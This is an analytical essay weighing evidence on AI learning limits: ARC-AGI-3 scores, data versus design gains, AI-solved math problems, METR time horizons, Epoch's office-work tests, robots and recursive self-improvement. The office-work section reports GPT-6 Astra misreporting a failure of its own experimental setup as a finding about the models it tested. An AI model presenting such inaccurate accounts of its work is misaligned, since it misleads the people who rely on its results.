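The Apple study tested models from early 2025. Meyerson and colleagues' system later solved the 20-disk puzzle without an error, but only because the researchers had divided the task into single moves. Current models can also get around the problem by writing a program. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra run code during a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find paths, added rules for combat and then modeled the patrols. Marcus would call that neurosymbolic. Because an employer would let deployed systems use code, the Apple result is less relevant to whether they can do such work.

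### Learning an unfamiliar game

Textbooks explain how to solve the Towers of Hanoi, so a model can do well by recalling the method. *ARC-AGI-3* tries to rule this out with new games that come without instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player has to work out what the actions do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

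The score for a level is the number of actions a typical successful human player took divided by the number the model took, with the result squared. A model that needs 100 actions where the person needed 10 scores 1%. Reasoning between moves does not count as an action. Later levels carry more weight, and a cap on each level's score stops a lucky shortcut from making up for failures elsewhere.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it if at least two finished every level. ARC Prize's frequent statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore does not mean that most people finish all of them. The human baseline for each level excludes anyone who failed to complete that level.

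When the test came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. ARC Prize's leaderboard lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% on July 9 and Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% on July 24. Its November entries include Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and GPT-6.2 at 100%. Progress has been much more uneven outside the leading laboratories. In November, Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the previous ARC test but only 2.55% on this one.

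The scores depend heavily on what the model can remember during a game. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with only its own notes to rely on. Its score rose to 99.9% when the system also preserved its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect for GPT-5.6. GPT-6.2's perfect score also relied on the fuller memory, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

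The weights stayed fixed in both setups, so better memory of the current game was enough to close most of the gap. But a game is short, so the result does not show that the same method would work for what an employee learns over six months.

The results also count strongly against the claim that models need far more experience than people to learn anything new. With the fuller memory, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before launch, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI. It now reports that once a leading model works out the rules, the model generally plays about as efficiently as a person. GPT-6 Astra was much more expensive, at roughly $340 per game, compared with about $13 plus a small bonus for a human tester.

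Models may have improved so quickly because they became better at learning, or because developers trained them on many similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that a developer could generate millions of lookalike tasks. It also reports that Gemini 3 used the numerical color codes from earlier ARC tests without being told them, which is evidence that it had seen a lot of material from those tests. The designers deliberately made the private games different from the public ones, which limits this problem but does not remove it. If practice on similar games explains most of the gain, that supports Patel's view that skill rises where developers supply the data.

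Some of the original gap may also have come from the visual format. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes text versions of five ARC-AGI-3 games, which removed the grid but kept as much of the logic as possible. On these versions, people no longer needed fewer steps than Gemini 3.1 Pro, although that model had scored only 0.40% on the original test in March. The translations were inexact, so this result is suggestive at best. ARC Prize cites evidence against this explanation. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one of the visual games when given a strategy that people had prepared, so it could evidently read the grid.

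People do not start from nothing either. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) changed the appearance of a simple game to hide familiar cues. Hiding some of these cues increased the time people needed from about two minutes to more than 20. Knowing how objects usually look and behave was especially useful. ARC-AGI-3 deliberately lets players use such basic knowledge, so its human baseline measures learning together with a lifetime of experience. A model's score likewise includes whatever it learned about games in training. Chollet's definition of intelligence requires a correction for prior knowledge for both people and models, but nobody knows how to calculate it.

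### Better data or better learners

If models still have poor sample efficiency, as Patel argues, most of their progress should have come from better data. Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model, and a public collection of training text. They trained models using combinations of recipes and text from different years, then tested them on ten fairly easy sets of questions.

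With newer data, models reached the same performance using 12.0 times less computation. Newer model recipes reduced computation by a factor of 3.7. The two improvements were mostly independent, in that a newer recipe helped about as much with old data as with new. If the factors multiply, the total gain is about 44-fold.

This supports Patel's account of where progress came from, at least for small models. The largest experiments used 10^19 arithmetic operations, over a million times fewer than a frontier model needs. Patel and Han point out that careful filtering probably matters more for small models, which have little room for useless text. They also think the main value of newer model designs was to make very large training runs possible, which experiments with small runs cannot measure. They did not study reinforcement learning or text written by other models, both of which have become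 important.

Another limitation is that they measured savings in computation, whereas Patel wants to know about learning from fewer examples. A new design could use less computation per training step and still need just as much text, or it could learn more from each page but use more computation.

Their comparison also stops at 2025, and more recent progress may have a different source. ARC-AGI-3 scores jumped during 2026, as one would expect if developers had found a better way for models to learn, but larger training runs, better data, or both could also have caused the jump. Separating these causes would require training old and new designs on the same data with the same amount of computation, as Patel and Han did, but at a scale that only a few companies can afford.

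## How finished systems do at mathematics, long tasks, office work and physical tasks

A controlled experiment can show that a model lacks an ability, but not whether valuable work requires it. The performance of finished systems is better evidence of that, because they can use notes, code and as much computation as their owners will pay for.

### Mathematics

Marcus expects models to fail on problems unlike their training data. Open problems in mathematics are a severe test of this prediction, because nobody has published an answer for a model to recall and one false step can invalidate a proof. AI systems solved several famous open problems in autumn 2026.

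Patel's *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. This Millennium Prize problem is to determine whether the standard equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions in three dimensions. On October 18, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI presents the proof in its post *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

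In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The theorem concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Both add up the same products, but the determinant gives half of them a minus sign, which makes it easy to compute. The theorem establishes that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the size of the grid.

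Patel concedes that AI has made more progress in parts of mathematics where results are easy to check, such as finding counterexamples, than in building theories. But a proof that VP ≠ VNP has to rule out every fast method, including those nobody has thought of, so a system could not have found it by testing candidates one at a time, as it might find a counterexample. Together these results refute any claim that LLM-based systems cannot reason correctly about new problems.

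These successes do not refute Marcus's narrower claim about reliability. Laboratories publish the problems their systems solve, and readers cannot tell from such a list how many attempts failed. In mathematics the failures do little harm, because software can check a proof however many attempts came before it. Both VP ≠ VNP proofs have versions written for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from explicit rules.

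Lean is a symbolic system, so Marcus can count these results in favor of his remedy, as he did with Claude Code. But a neural network chose the argument and wrote the proof that Lean checked. The models found the local smoothing proof a day before it was put into Lean, so Lean only confirmed an existing argument, although the models may have run other code during the search. Since the networks can operate such tools themselves, the remaining gap is that many kinds of work have no checker.

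Patel quotes a different objection from the philosopher Toby Ord, who grants that AI systems are starting to automate proof but sees "very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions" or open up profound new fields. Group theory and topology, for example, have mattered more to mathematics than most of the conjectures settled with them. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without this ability. If both are right, a system can do some of the hardest work in a profession while people still decide what is worth working on.

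The proofs are also evidence that this kind of work doesn't require continual learning. A mathematician spends years learning enough to attack such a problem, whereas the OpenAI system needed less than four days on Navier–Stokes. The knowledge it needed was already in its training or fitted into the run.

### Long tasks

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. In March 2025, the best models had a horizon of about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

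Few employers would accept work that fails half the time. If a model is equally likely to fail in every hour of a task, its chance of completing a task of t hours is 0.5^(t/27), which is LeCun's compounding-error formula with hours in place of tokens. The task length for a success rate p is then

t = 27 × ln(p)/ln(0.5)

This gives about 8.7 hours at 80% success and only 23 minutes at 99%.

OpenAI's GPT-5, an earlier model, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, according to METR figures that tdo (2025) collected in *tdko's Shortform*. With a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon would have been longer, at 44 minutes. If the newest models have the same ratio between the two horizons, their 27-hour horizon at 50% corresponds to about 5 hours at 80%.

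The likely reason is that tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, so a model fails some short tasks and completes some very long ones. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for AI rose steadily with task length, except among tasks that take a person between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Compounding errors therefore cannot be the main reason models fail tasks in that range, because they would make a 30-minute task much harder than a 2-minute one.

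The time horizons are rough estimates. METR (2026) timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in its January 2026 set that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual differences between people, would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3, turning a 27-hour horizon into 12 or 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than the horizons themselves.

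People also fail long tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that METR's human testers completed only about half of the one-hour tasks. But many of the testers lacked the necessary expertise or gave up, and neither is a good reason for a model to fail.

Two models with the same average success rate can also differ in a way that matters to an employer. One might always complete the same 80% of its tasks and always fail the other 20%, while another has an 80% chance on every task. An employer could learn which jobs to give the first model but would have to check everything from the second. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured reliability separately from accuracy, scoring 14 models on whether they behave the same way on repeated runs, cope with small changes to a task, fail predictably, and avoid severe errors.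 It found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. That supports Marcus, but the study, from early 2026, predates the current leading models.

Newer data from inside the laboratories also suggest that performance on real work lags behind. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. This puts the task length at which they succeed half the time at around two or three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's highest figure. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

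The gap is wider at higher success rates. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated the time horizons that METR's method would give for the models OpenAI and Google use internally. At 80% success, his estimates were 33 times the horizon OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times the horizon Google measured on its own. His figures imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He thinks benchmarks favor clear-cut tasks because a program has to be able to grade them.

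Naam did not compare the same models on both kinds of task. He converted scores on a general index of capability into METR horizons, which adds error. A few impossible tasks would also lower the internal figures sharply. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, a model would need to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Still, only very large errors could explain away a factor of 33.

It is less clear why real work is harder for models. An engineer at OpenAI has months of experience with the company's code, while a model starts each session with none, so the continual-learning claim would predict that models do worse. But private code is also rare in training data, so poor generalization would produce the same pattern. Comparing models with capable engineers in their first week at the company would help distinguish the two explanations.

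### Office work

Epoch AI tested models on tasks that its staff do regularly, including designing graphics, planning research and writing short articles, and graded their work against the standard it expects of employees. The October round covered six models and 11 tasks. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements, and point out that a person who handed in such work would have to revise it.

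*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models met the standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. This gap is a good reason not to infer usefulness at work from benchmarks alone.

The recorded failures fit some diagnoses better than others:

- **A flawed experiment.** In a pilot study, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the failures as an important finding about those models. A careful researcher would have suspected the setup. This looks like the weak reasoning that Marcus describes, or the failure to notice mistakes that Greenblatt describes.
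- **A cluttered chart.** Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but crammed too much into its chart, while an Epoch designer produced a clean, simple one. The examples were all in the prompt, so forgetting was not the problem. The model failed to extract the principle behind them, as Sutskever and Chollet would expect.
- **Poor judgment of its own work.** In the November round, models relied on their first attempts, struggled to pick out the key findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people.

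The last failure affects several of the proposed remedies. A system must recognize its errors to repair them or to learn from experience. A model that kept learning after release but preferred its own worse drafts would learn the wrong lessons unless a person corrected it, so continual learning would first require better judgment.

METR found that models were similarly weak at tasks without a clear right answer. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

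Continual learning may still be part of the answer. Epoch judges the models against employees who have absorbed its preferences over months or years, so the test compares a newcomer with experienced staff. On one task, analyzing a data center, Epoch could compare the models with an outside contractor, and two Claude models reached the contractor's level. One task is weak evidence, but we would expect this result if part of the remaining gap comes from a lack of experience in a particular workplace.

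Models with fixed weights have still automated some work. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

### Physical tasks

LeCun's examples were a teenager who learns to drive in a few hours and a robot that can do a task without training for it. Driverless cars now operate on public roads, in some places more safely than people drive. In a 2025 study of 56.7 million driverless miles, researchers at the taxi company Waymo found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than they would expect from human drivers in the same areas. Newly licensed teenagers crash more than almost any other group of drivers.

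LeCun's claim still holds as worded, because he spoke of a car that drives itself in all conditions. Waymo operates in areas that it has mapped in detail, and remote staff advise its cars in confusing situations. Even that took millions of miles on the road and billions in simulation, so a teenager learning to drive is a good example of human sample efficiency. But a company can train a system once and copy it to every car, so the example does not show that a machine must learn like a teenager to drive.

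The household robot is a better example for LeCun. In 2025 Physical Intelligence described π0.5, a robot model built on a network trained on images and text. It cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes outside its training data. After training in about 100 environments, it did nearly as well in a new home as a model trained in that home. Unlike LeCun's planner, the network does not compare the predicted effects of different actions before choosing one. So a robot can generalize to new rooms without LeCun's design, though π0.5 had been trained on the same kinds of chores.

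New chores are harder for robots. When the company 1X began taking orders for its $20,000 household robot Neo in October 2025, it planned to have human operators remotely guide the robot through jobs it could not yet do. This fits LeCun's prediction of slow progress in the physical world and Patel's equally well, since the web contains trillions of words but few recordings of what a robot's motors did and what happened next. V-JEPA 2's results are some evidence that world models could reduce the need for such recordings, though only for simple tasks with a robot arm.

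### Whether AI researchers could remove the barriers

These gaps would matter much less if AI could do the research needed to close them. Patel, who had argued for over a year that weak learning would hold AI back, took this view in a November 2026 essay. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In the essay, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

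Patel still doesn't think that current models learn well. In a follow-up discussion, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says they are worse than people at almost everything in the economy and that GPT-6 cannot be his video editor. But he argues that AI research suits their strengths. In mathematics, a proved conjecture is valuable mainly for the ideas it leads to, so Ord's objection has force there. An AI laboratory, however, wants whatever makes training cheaper or models smarter, even if nobody understands why it works. Models could find many such improvements through persistence and wide reading. Patel cites Sholto Douglas, who thinks that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier from ideas already in circulation.

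There is some evidence that this has started. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed three months of work inside the company. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), its main result was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to the company's September post *Research acceleration* (2026).

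Patel answers an objection from Cindy Wu, who wrote that before anyone can improve a metric, someone has to define it in a way that a system cannot game. She considers defining such a metric most of the work of building general AI. Patel replies that good metrics exist, such as prediction error on unseen text, the number of open mathematical problems a system solves, and whether a model that has read nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity. He also suggests measuring how fast a system masters an unfamiliar video game.

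The video game metric has already proved a weak guide. ARC-AGI-3 measures almost exactly this, and GPT-6.2 scored 100% on it in the same month that it met only 65% of Epoch's requirements for office work. Wu's objection therefore looks stronger than Patel allows, at least for any single metric. Patel's best answer is that a real improvement in learning should raise scores on many different measures at once, as the transformer did when it spread from translation to text and images.

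Wu also objected that Patel overlooks the difficulty of getting the right data. Patel answers that pretraining data improved mainly because AI researchers found better ways to filter text and generate more of it, and that automated researchers could do this too. That agrees with his experiments with Han, but later training still relies on the human experts he described in June. An automated AI researcher may not be able to replace a banker or a nurse in that role.

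Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that automated researchers could get around this by developing a sample-efficient learning algorithm inside a data center. They could then apply it to ordinary jobs, where it would need no more examples than a person does. The paper's reasoning is that a learning algorithm generalizes well even though the networks it trains do not. AlphaZero used the same algorithm to master chess and Go, although a network trained on chess is no use at Go.

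Forethought expects weak generalization to slow this down. Today's models can work with the transformer because they were trained on millions of human-written posts and programs about it. When AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist, so the AI may be worse at working with the new design than with the transformer. Data quality will be another problem, because laboratories can pay experts for good examples of skills the experts have, but not of skills that no expert has.

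These handicaps need not stop progress from accelerating. Suppose the first advance takes one year and each later one takes 70% as long as the one before. An unlimited series of advances would then take about 3.3 years. If weak generalization made every advance take 50% longer, each would still take 70% as long as the one before, and the series would take 5 years. This assumes that advances would otherwise get shorter and that the handicap does not grow.

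It also applies only once AI can do about as much AI research as people can. Forethought accepts that a lack of data could delay that point, since there is plenty of code to learn from but much less material that demonstrates good research judgment. In Epoch's tests, models did badly at choosing worthwhile experiments and recognizing flawed results.
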